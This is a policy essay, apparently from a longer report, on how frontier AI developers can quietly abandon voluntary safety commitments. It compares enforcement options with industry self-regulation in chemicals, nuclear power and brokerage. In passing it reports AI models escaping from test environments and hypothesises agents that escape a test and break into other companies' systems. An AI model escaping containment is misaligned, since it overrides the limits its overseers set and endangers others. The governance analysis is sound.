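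That average comes from states that chose to leave. Suppose ten members would each lose 10 by leaving and ten others would each lose 200. If only the first ten leave, a study of the leavers will find an average loss of 10, even though the other half stayed because they would have lost 200. The finding does show that many states can leave with little loss, but it is much weaker evidence about the states that stayed.

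### How a company can leave without announcing it

A company can leave openly by announcing that it no longer supports a promise. Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments of 2024 set a notice period, so a signatory could do this immediately. But an announcement attracts press coverage and questions from officials, and a company can abandon a promise in less conspicuous ways.

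The simplest way for a company to leave is to narrow its promise. OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in 2025, and Anthropic's pledge to pause no longer applies when the company lacks a significant lead over competitors. Both companies still had published frameworks afterwards, so a customer who checked only whether a framework existed would have noticed no change.

A developer can also keep the wording of a promise but change which models it covers. Suppose a rule applies to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The developer can stop at $0.9\times10^{26}$ and add the missing ability later by connecting the model to tools. If the rule covers only commercial releases, the developer can also call a system a research preview or an internal tool.

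Cutting access is harder to judge from outside. The company stays a member but gives the examiners fewer queries, an older version of the model or no view of its internal work, perhaps citing security. That may be the real reason. Anthropic halted outside evaluations of hacking ability in August 2026 after its own models had escaped from test environments. But a developer with something to hide could take the same step and give the same reason.

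A developer could also move risky training to a joint venture or a foreign partner, because a promise usually binds only the company that signed it. Lawyers deal with this by extending the contract to every business the developer controls, but a partner in which it holds 40 per cent may not count as controlled.

A merger can leave it unclear who must keep a company's promises. A buyer that acquires a whole company normally takes on its contracts, but one that buys only its assets or hires its staff may not, and a pledge that was never a contract may bind nobody afterwards. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, one of the first seven signatories of the White House commitments. Those people still worked under the same pledge only because Microsoft happened to have signed it too. A merger can also extend a promise to a parent company. Officials began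 to list SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, as the party to the White House accord.

Finally, new leaders may not share the old ones' intentions, and the old ones may resist being removed. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to go to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose its board. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the company's filing for its share sale, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

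Governments are no better than company leaders at binding their successors. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under Reagan and returned under George W. Bush, then left under Trump and returned under Biden. In 2025 it announced that it would leave again.

These quiet routes matter because a member will choose the way out that loses it the least. Suppose a developer would gain 100 by breaking the rule but lose 120 by leaving openly, so it won't leave openly. If it instead changes the definition of a covered model, and customers and officials have only a 30 per cent chance of recognising the change as an exit, its expected loss is $0.3 \times 120 = 36$. This is less than the gain of 100, so the developer takes that route. The shared body would do better to write the definitions itself and to treat a refusal of access as notice of withdrawal.

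### Who could punish a departure

Customers can punish a developer more quickly than anyone else can. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Total revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, so Anthropic could lose roughly $1.1 billion a year if both customers left. If they cared about its membership of a shared body, Anthropic would have a strong reason to stay in it.

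Customers may care more about having the newest model than about whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributes its customers' usage, and so its revenue, to new models, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. A customer who can leave over a broken safety promise can also leave because a rival released a better model while Anthropic waited. Which reason for leaving worries Anthropic more will depend on the customer. A hospital or bank that has to answer to its own regulator gives Anthropic more reason to keep its promise than a start-up looking for the best programming assistant does.

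Investors could also react either way if a company left a shared body. In the same prospectus, Anthropic describes the returns on safety spending as unclear but says it believes "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy systems. Investors who share that belief might sell after a departure, while those who bought the shares for fast growth might welcome it. Shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives a company selling shares to the public a legal reason to be careful, but also a reason to promise less. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic commits in the filing to admitting embedded evaluators but makes any slowdown conditional on the whole industry joining in.

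Staff can do a company great harm by leaving, since few others can do their jobs. But the events at OpenAI in 2023 show that they may use this power to defend their chief executive against an oversight body. Many also own shares that lose value if a delay lets a rival get ahead. Their threat to resign protects a safety promise only if enough of them joined because of that promise.

A developer that leaves might also lose its insurance or pay more for it. This would matter more to a small company than a large one. Thezvi puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, which could cover most accidents without insurance.

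The prospect of a stricter law could deter every developer from leaving, since an open departure would give legislators a reason to stop relying on promises. The public might well support them. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, and as long as he does, a company that leaves has more to fear from state governments than from the federal government.

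### What a court can do to a company

Leaving may be harder for a company than for a state, because a company is subject to a legal system that can take its money and order it to stop. Helfer observes that few treaties outside trade carry a credible threat of financial penalties. An ordinary commercial contract does, and a judge may forbid a threatened breach before it happens.

A public pledge is usually not a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return for it. But a shared body could write its rules into a membership agreement that every developer signs. If a developer released a model that had failed its test, the body or the other members could sue. Contract law mainly compensates people for losses they can prove, so a rival would have to show how many sales it lost by waiting while the other company released. Members of the public harmed by the model would normally have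 no claim under an agreement they never signed.

American law also offers a way to enforce commitments without a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. A July 2023 legal commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”*, argued within days of the first White House commitments that the agency could enforce them. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. State governments have almost identical powers.

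To win a case about a broken safety promise, the FTC would have to prove that the company made a material representation, omission or promise that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the standard. The FTC wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Showing that a company had made a promise would be the easy part. The FTC holds AI companies to their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. According to the 2023 commentary, the agency also considers a statement's overall impression on an ordinary person, so careful wording deep in a document may not protect the company.

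Whether anyone can prove the promise was misleading depends on how specific it was. The company's records would show whether "We test every model for hacking ability before release" is true, but "We put safety first" is hard to disprove. Sayyed (2026), commenting on a proposed FTC policy, lists recent cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over what their AI products could do, which someone can test. A promise to hold back a future model is instead a statement of intention, which the company may have meant at the time.

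Timing can make the FTC's case even harder. Suppose a developer promises in January to hold back any model that fails, publicly rewrites the promise in May, and releases a failed model in June. Because the developer no longer claims to hold such models back by June, the FTC would have to show that the January promise was already misleading, or that the developer never properly told customers who had relied on it when buying about the change. The quiet forms of exit are therefore useful to a company even where the law forbids deception.

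The agency would also have to show that the promise was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do. A parent would plainly care whether a chatbot had passed a test for harm to children. It would be harder to convince a judge that people chose a subscription because the developer had promised not to use an untested model internally. Rivals care most about the promise on internal use, but this law does not protect them. In *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025), FTC staff wrote that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond" the agency's immediate concerns.

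The agency's interest in safety has since grown. In October 2026 it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and safeguards. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the demand also covers marketing materials, where an investigator would look for promises to customers. Such a demand is only the start of an investigation and may not lead to a case.

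The penalty could range from trivial to enormous. A company's first deception case usually ends in an order, with fines only if it later violates that order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for misleading users of Apple's browser about tracking while already under such an order. No frontier developer would give up an important release to avoid a fine that size. Lawsuits by US states can cost far more. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot harmed children and that the company misled adults. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. Because that settlement was over alleged harm to children, a company that broke a promise without visibly hurting anyone could expect to pay much less.

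Courts might also make it pointless for a company to leave. The Cato Institute suggests that judges could come to treat the practices in the White House accord as the industry's standard of care. An injured person could then argue that a developer without an outside auditor was negligent, even if it had left the accord or never signed it. The institute adds that such a standard would emerge only case by case, which could take years.

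A government can also take cruder measures against a company. The institute cites export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example of what can amount to a ban from the market, and worries that nothing in the accord limits when officials may use such measures. Few states could do anything comparable to another great power. A company would fear that threat, but outsiders could not rely on it to make the company keep a safety promise, because officials might act on it over an unrelated dispute or not act on it at all.

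### Devices that make leaving more expensive

A company that wants people to believe its promise can arrange in advance to lose something if it leaves. The following ways of doing this are familiar elsewhere, but none of the joint promises of 2023, 2024 and September 2026 uses any of them.

| Device | Who enforces it | Where people already use it | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Other members, or a court if a contract contains it | Most international organisations, for six months to a year | The member stays in name and stops cooperating |
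| Forfeitable bond | Whoever holds the money | US mines, to guarantee that the owner restores the land | The sum is too small, or a court refuses to enforce it |
| Escrow | A neutral agent | Software companies deposit source code for their customers | The developer keeps a copy |
| Customer contract | The customer, in court | Card companies make shops follow a security standard | Customers waive the clause to get a new model |
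| Insurance terms | The insurer | Marine insurers ask for a certificate that a ship is sound | The developer covers its own losses |
| Licence tied to membership | A regulator, or the owner of a certification mark | US stockbrokers have to join a self-regulatory organisation | The company operates from another country |

A notice period is the easiest safeguard to adopt. In the example of the withheld model, repairs take three months. If members had to obey the rules for three months after resigning, the developer would gain nothing by resigning over that model, because it would have fixed the fault by the time it was free to release. Rivals would also get time to respond, which would make it safer for them to hold back. Helfer describes the same effect among states, which invest less in keeping an agreement if they fear that their partners may soon quit. To avoid a repeat of the North Korean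 case, the body should make any member that cancels its notice serve the full period if it resigns again. Otherwise a developer could serve most of the period when it had no reason to leave, cancel, and later quit with only a day's notice.

A bond has to be larger than the gain from leaving. If a three-month delay would cost a developer $1 billion, a deposit of $100 million won't stop it from leaving. A deposit of $1 billion would cost the developer about $50 million a year if it could otherwise have earned 5 per cent on the money, and nearly nothing if the holder invests the money and passes on the income. A company with $131 billion in cash can afford this. The obstacle is that American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment that far exceeds a reasonable estimate of the harm, because they regard it as a penalty. This limits the bond to the damage done to the other party, but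 deterrence requires it to match the gain from leaving, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties. A statute could remove the conflict by requiring the bond, which is how mining bonds work.

Escrow means that a neutral agent holds something and hands it over only when agreed conditions are met. A developer could deposit a model's weights and get them back after the model passes its test, but this would not constrain a developer that still had another copy. An extra copy would also give thieves another target. Escrow works better for things that only one person can hold at a time. For example, a founder might deposit shares and instruct the agent to vote them if the company leaves the shared body. The agent would need the independence to do so against the founder's wishes.

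Contracts can turn the risk that customers will leave into a definite loss for the developer. A large buyer could insist on a refund and the right to cancel if the developer quits the body or releases a model that failed a test. The buyer has a strong incentive to enforce the refund, but it can also waive the clause, and may gladly do so if it wants the failed model. A clause is harder to negotiate away when many customers have it than when only two do.

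An insurer could require membership in a shared oversight body as a condition of cover, and would lose its own money if it judged badly. But it would consider only the losses it has insured. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion or $100 billion of damage, though the second is far worse for the public. Insurers may also exclude the largest AI risks, which would leave them with no reason to inspect for those.

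Membership can also carry a legal privilege that the company loses when it leaves. Under the US law on children's online privacy, companies that follow an industry program approved by the FTC count as complying. A body for AI testing could work similarly if a statute gave its approval legal weight, as some proposals for approved verifiers would. Even without a statute, the body could own a certification mark and allow only members in good standing to display it. A company that left and kept using the mark would make a specific, checkable and false claim to its customers, and the Safe Harbor cases show that the FTC will act on such claims. Losing the mark matters only while buyers look for it. A legally required licence does not depend on buyers, but it gives existing members a way to keep out new competitors.

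## What happened when other industries policed themselves together?

Some American industries have had shared oversight bodies for decades, so there is evidence of what they achieved. Chemical companies could remain members of their industry's program even if they did little to meet its standards. Owners of nuclear reactors risk losing the insurance they need if they quit their industry's inspection body. A stockbroking firm expelled from its self-regulatory organisation cannot lawfully do most business with the public.

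### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living close to a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Careful companies therefore suffered when careless ones had accidents, which gave them a reason to want rules for the whole industry. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and officials regard as untrustworthy, dangerous or lacking self-control.

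The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in October 1989. All of its roughly 180 member companies had to adopt it. The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, emergencies, transport and the use of products.

The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

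Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the program, but it had not expelled any for this reason when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of punishment was partly due to competition law, which often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

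Members had agreed to make their safety and environmental policies public, so outsiders could test that promise by telephone. In 1992, a campaign group called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their policies. Only 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated its calls in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the required information. The reviewers looked at how companies managed the program and did not check for violations of regulations.

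### Which companies joined, and whether they polluted less

King and Lenox could measure pollution because American law requires factories above a certain size to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they belong to a voluntary program. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996.

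A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They took the weights from the government's thresholds for reporting a spill, which are one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A hundred pounds of arsenic therefore counts as 100, and the same amount of the alcohol as 0.02. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year:

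$$E^{*}=\alpha+\beta_1 s+\beta_2 s^2,$$

where $s$ is the plant's size and the other terms are estimated separately for each branch and year. A plant that emitted more than $E^{*}$ was dirty for its kind. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as were those that specialised in chemicals. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, as were those in more polluting branches of the industry. Some may have wanted to hide behind the program's reputation, and others may have wanted help in cleaning up. The data aren't enough to tell these motives apart.

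Members then improved more slowly than other companies. Their relative score improved by 0.045 less per year, where 1 is one standard deviation among comparable plants. This difference was statistically significant, but not when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox therefore call the finding of slower improvement weakly supported, but they are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement.

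After the program began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. One possible explanation is that the program drew public attention to the companies outside it. Another is that members had reported their early emissions more fully, which made them look dirtier at the start.

The industry's total toxic emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that it would probably have made anyway.

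Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade-association programs in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). They concluded that programs without a credible threat of expulsion are more likely to attract poor performers. So while joining a strict body can be a good sign about a developer, as noted earlier, joining a lenient one may reveal nothing or even be a bad sign.

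Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001. They tried to separate the program's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. One of their methods relies on companies joining with all their plants at once. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing about that plant has changed.

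A study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants studied was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the same researchers used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee. Their main estimate had a range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase, so it could not be distinguished from zero. Members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s, against 2.6 per cent for other plants, but members' plants were larger and had started out dirtier, and their advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed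 for such differences. None of these studies found that the program reduced pollution.

### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two researchers found that the program did reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, counted accidents at 2,963 chemical plants over the same years. In their main estimate, membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction.

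Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, over almost 24,000 plant-years. Members had a higher rate of these accidents, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 elsewhere. To isolate the program's effect, the researchers looked for something that would lead a company to join but would not itself affect accidents. They chose the share of its emissions that the law already required it to cut. A company with a large share had to spend the money anyway, so joining a program with a pollution code cost it little extra. The filters and incinerators that remove those emissions do not prevent accidents such as falls or tank explosions.

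The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The estimate also implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the program, nearly four times the rate at other plants. That is possible, because members ran larger and more hazardous plants, but so few accidents are weak evidence for such a large difference. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The program probably helped, but perhaps much less than the headline figure suggests.

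Both results can be true because preventing accidents was more profitable for members than reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain that an accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can prevent many accidents by being more attentive, and workers cooperate because accidents hurt them. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and the company may gain nothing from it, since several of the chemicals were unregulated.

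The program gave chief executives a reason to pay attention. They had to sign the yearly report, and at quarterly regional meetings the heads of leading companies pressed those whose companies were behind. This was enough where companies already stood to gain from complying but had neglected it, and not enough where compliance was against their interests.

### What outside certification changed

The association tightened the program in 2002. A spokesman responded to the King and Lenox findings that year by citing a new management system and a mandatory security program checked by outsiders, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, the association required every member to get a certificate from an outside auditor by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

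Two studies found no measurable benefit from the outside checks that many critics had asked for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

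An effect too small to detect is still possible, especially on accidents, which are rare. Safety may also have had little room left to improve. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that the program as a whole no longer reduced accidents significantly between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that it helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies had caught up.

The auditors certified that a company had a proper system for managing safety and pollution, which probably matters too, because a company can have an excellent system for setting targets and still set easy ones.

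Members meanwhile gained some benefits whether or not they polluted less. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less after the program began. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, report that government safety inspectors gave members fewer and possibly more lenient planned inspections, which are not triggered by a plant's current performance. If membership alone brings relief from inspectors, a company has less reason to do what membership is supposed to require.

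### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

In March 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania badly damaged a reactor and public trust in nuclear power. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, the utilities that owned reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

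INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work, examine maintenance and interview people. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and tells the owner the result, but not the public. The chief executives meet once a year and learn how their plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it.

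The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, and it requires reactor owners to belong to INPO. Federal rules require owners to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO could find it hard to keep its reactors running.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, takes its title from the fact that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all the owners. According to King and Lenox, Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He also thought it depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

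The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's influence depended on the regulator. For years INPO had criticised the way the plant was run, but its owner did not fix the problems. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. While the owner was losing money from the shutdown, INPO sent it a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

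American reactors became much more reliable. Their output rose from less than 60 per cent of its potential in 1980 to about 90 per cent in the early 2000s, mostly because they spent less time shut down. Output is only an indirect measure of safety, but some of the improvement came from fewer emergency shutdowns, which are themselves a safety concern.

It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. After 1979 the NRC also demanded better training, control rooms and emergency procedures, and operators gained experience. From 1999, utilities also sold nearly half the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Davis and Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), link these sales and the accompanying mergers to a 10 per cent increase in operating performance. Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found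 that safety at the reactors that were sold did not get worse, and improved on some measures.

INPO inspected both the sold and the unsold reactors, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The sales can't explain most of the long-term rise in output either, because most of it came before 1999. The remaining possible explanations are INPO, the NRC and growing experience, which all affected every plant at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that self-regulation is generally hard to evaluate in concentrated industries, because nearly all the companies join at once and leave none for comparison.

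INPO's inspections could also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant.

### Stockbrokers and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that makes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms and the people who work for them. After the stock market crash of 1929 and the scandals that followed, Congress passed a law in 1938 that let brokers' associations regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under this law the next year, and in 2007 it merged with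 the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

Brokers could originally stay outside the association, and some registered directly with the SEC instead. Congress ended that option in 1983. Since then, almost every firm that trades securities with the public has had to join, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't quit and stay in the same business.

FINRA examines firms, monitors trading and investigates complaints. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or make it repay customers, and it can bar a person from working for any member. In a typical year it suspends or bars several hundred people but expels only a handful of firms, mostly small ones. Its largest penalty to date, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was about $70 million, or about 7 per cent of the firm's revenue in the previous year. The penalty was for misleading customers and for system failures, among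 other things.

The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Courts may require even more government involvement. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without that review. An industry body that relies on government power therefore has to follow government procedures, which can delay its most severe penalty.

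This supervision mattered most when the members were the problem. In 1994, the finance professors Christie and Schultz noticed that dealers on the NASDAQ stock market, which the NASD ran, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many of the largest stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, which benefited dealers at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and in 1996 censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers, who had great influence within it. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its boards.

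The association had compulsory membership and could expel members, but it had not expelled its most influential ones. Two outsiders found the pattern in trading data that anyone could obtain, and a government agency then forced the association to change.

Repeat misconduct remains common among brokers and advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers the public disciplinary records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those advisers found new jobs in the industry within a year.

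Firms could look up these records, but some hired the offenders anyway. The records are also incomplete, because a broker can ask an arbitrator to remove a customer's complaint. Honigsberg and Jacob, in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), found that brokers whose requests succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Many of the deleted complaints were evidently useful warnings. FINRA tightened the removal procedure in 2023.

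These findings show that a body can have strong legal powers and still let many known offenders keep working. They don't show how honest brokers would be without FINRA, because membership is compulsory, which leaves no similar group of brokers outside it to compare, and because better enforcement also puts more offences on record.

### Detection, penalties and the cost of leaving

| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
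|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds violations | Companies' own reports, with outside certificates from 2005 | Inspection by experts, some from other operators | Examinations, trading data, customer complaints |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, which it did not use in its first decade | Higher premiums, exposure to the regulator | Fines, expulsion, bans on individuals |
| What a member loses by leaving | The association's services and some reputation | Insurance it needs to run a reactor | The right to do most business with the public |
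| Government's role | Ordinary safety and pollution law | The NRC can shut a plant | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties |
| Measured result | No reduction in pollution; probably fewer accidents at first | Much better performance, with several possible causes | Frequent repeat misconduct, with no comparison group |

In the earlier model, a member complies only if it would lose more than it gains by cheating, and also by leaving. Responsible Care largely failed to meet either condition, and the pollution results match the model's prediction. A chemical company could set itself easy targets at almost no risk, so it had no need to leave.

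King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but can see what its members do. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later named outside coercion, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules as features of effective programs. The later history of Responsible Care suggests that impartial checks alone are not enough. The auditors after 2005 came from outside, but what they certified had little to do with how much a plant emitted.

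The comparison cannot prove that penalties made the difference, since the industries differ in many other ways. For example, nuclear operators had unusually strong reasons to prevent accidents even without INPO. Researchers could compare members with companies outside the body in only one of the three cases, and that body is the weakest of the three.

### Which conditions exist in frontier AI

Frontier AI has fewer companies than nuclear power had. Five chief executives can meet in one room, and each would know which of the others was behind. But expelling a member would be hard for such a small body. FINRA can expel a small broker without weakening itself, while a body of five that expelled one developer would lose a fifth of its members and could no longer see that developer's work. Unless the law required membership, the developer could keep building AI outside the body.

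Nuclear utilities also competed much less than AI developers do. Most of them sold electricity in their own areas at prices that state officials set, so a utility that taught another how to run a reactor safely lost no customers. An AI developer that explains how it made a model reliable may be giving away a selling point. Borrowing inspectors from other members worked well for INPO, but inspectors borrowed from AI developers would see a direct rival's secrets.

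AI developers share a reputation to some extent, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. A serious accident at one could bring stricter laws for all. But business customers know the companies by name and can switch to a rival within weeks, so an accident at one developer may also bring its rivals more customers. The more customers distinguish between developers, the less reason each developer has to pay for its competitors' safety.

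Measurement is a larger obstacle. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the government had been collecting emissions data from both members and non-members since before the program existed. Even with ten years of data in pounds of each chemical, researchers disagreed about whether members had become dirtier or merely failed to become cleaner. King and Lenox warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is, and no public record of near-accidents that covers every developer.

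Where results are hard to measure, auditors tend to check procedures instead. Under the White House accord of September 2026, an outside auditor checks whether a company's monitoring works. This is closer to the certificates of 2005, which had no detectable effect, than to a limit on emissions. AI audits could still work, especially if the auditor tests the monitoring by trying to get around it. But a certificate that a developer has a good system would be weak evidence that its models are safe.

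If all the frontier developers join a shared body at once, nobody will be able to compare members with non-members, just as with INPO. The body could make its effects easier to see by applying a new rule to some members a few months before the others, though with five companies the evidence would still be weak. It could also collect the same incident data for a year or two before its rules took effect, which would at least show whether the incident record improved afterward.

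AI development moves too fast for a schedule like INPO's. A reactor changes slowly, so an inspection can still be useful almost two years later. If a developer released a new model every four months, a body that visited every two years would see one release in six. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. FINRA's continuous trading data fits this problem better, and several proposals for AI oversight take FINRA as their model.

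The United States also has no equivalent of the NRC for AI, since no federal agency licenses frontier models or can routinely order one withdrawn for failing a safety test. A private body of developers would therefore start out closer to Responsible Care than to INPO or FINRA. If officials then planned fewer inspections of its members, as safety inspectors did with chemical companies, the body could leave the public less protected than before.

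In the accident study, members improved where carelessness was already losing them money and the remedy was mainly attention from managers. This suggests that a body without strong powers could still be useful for similar problems in AI, such as the theft of model weights, or agents that escape from a test and break into another company's systems. A promise to hold back a profitable model is more like a promise to reduce unregulated pollution, because the developer gives up profit by keeping the promise and other people get most of the benefit.

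## What testing have rival AI developers already shared?

Six rival AI developers belong to an association whose members exchange safety warnings, two have tested each other's models, and at least five have agreed to let the same American government office test theirs. Under all these arrangements, each developer still decides whether to release its own models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum's director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it still had six members (Meserole, 2026), and xAI is not one of them.

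The Frontier Model Forum's members fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each company, most of whom work on policy. The report gives the Forum's revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six companies split the 2025 figure equally, each paid $500,000.

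The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires a company to be able to build or widely deploy frontier models, publish guidelines for managing their risks, and support outside research and evaluations. The company must also show that it has safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The page mentions no right to inspect a member's models and no penalty for a member that ignores its own reviews.

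These conditions leave members a lot of freedom. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and it was still a member in June. This may not have broken the rules, which require a review process that could delay a release but don't specify when it must. The three-year funding commitment is also unlikely to constrain members. At $500,000 a year, it totals $1.5 million, which is trivial for a company that could lose a billion dollars by delaying a model.

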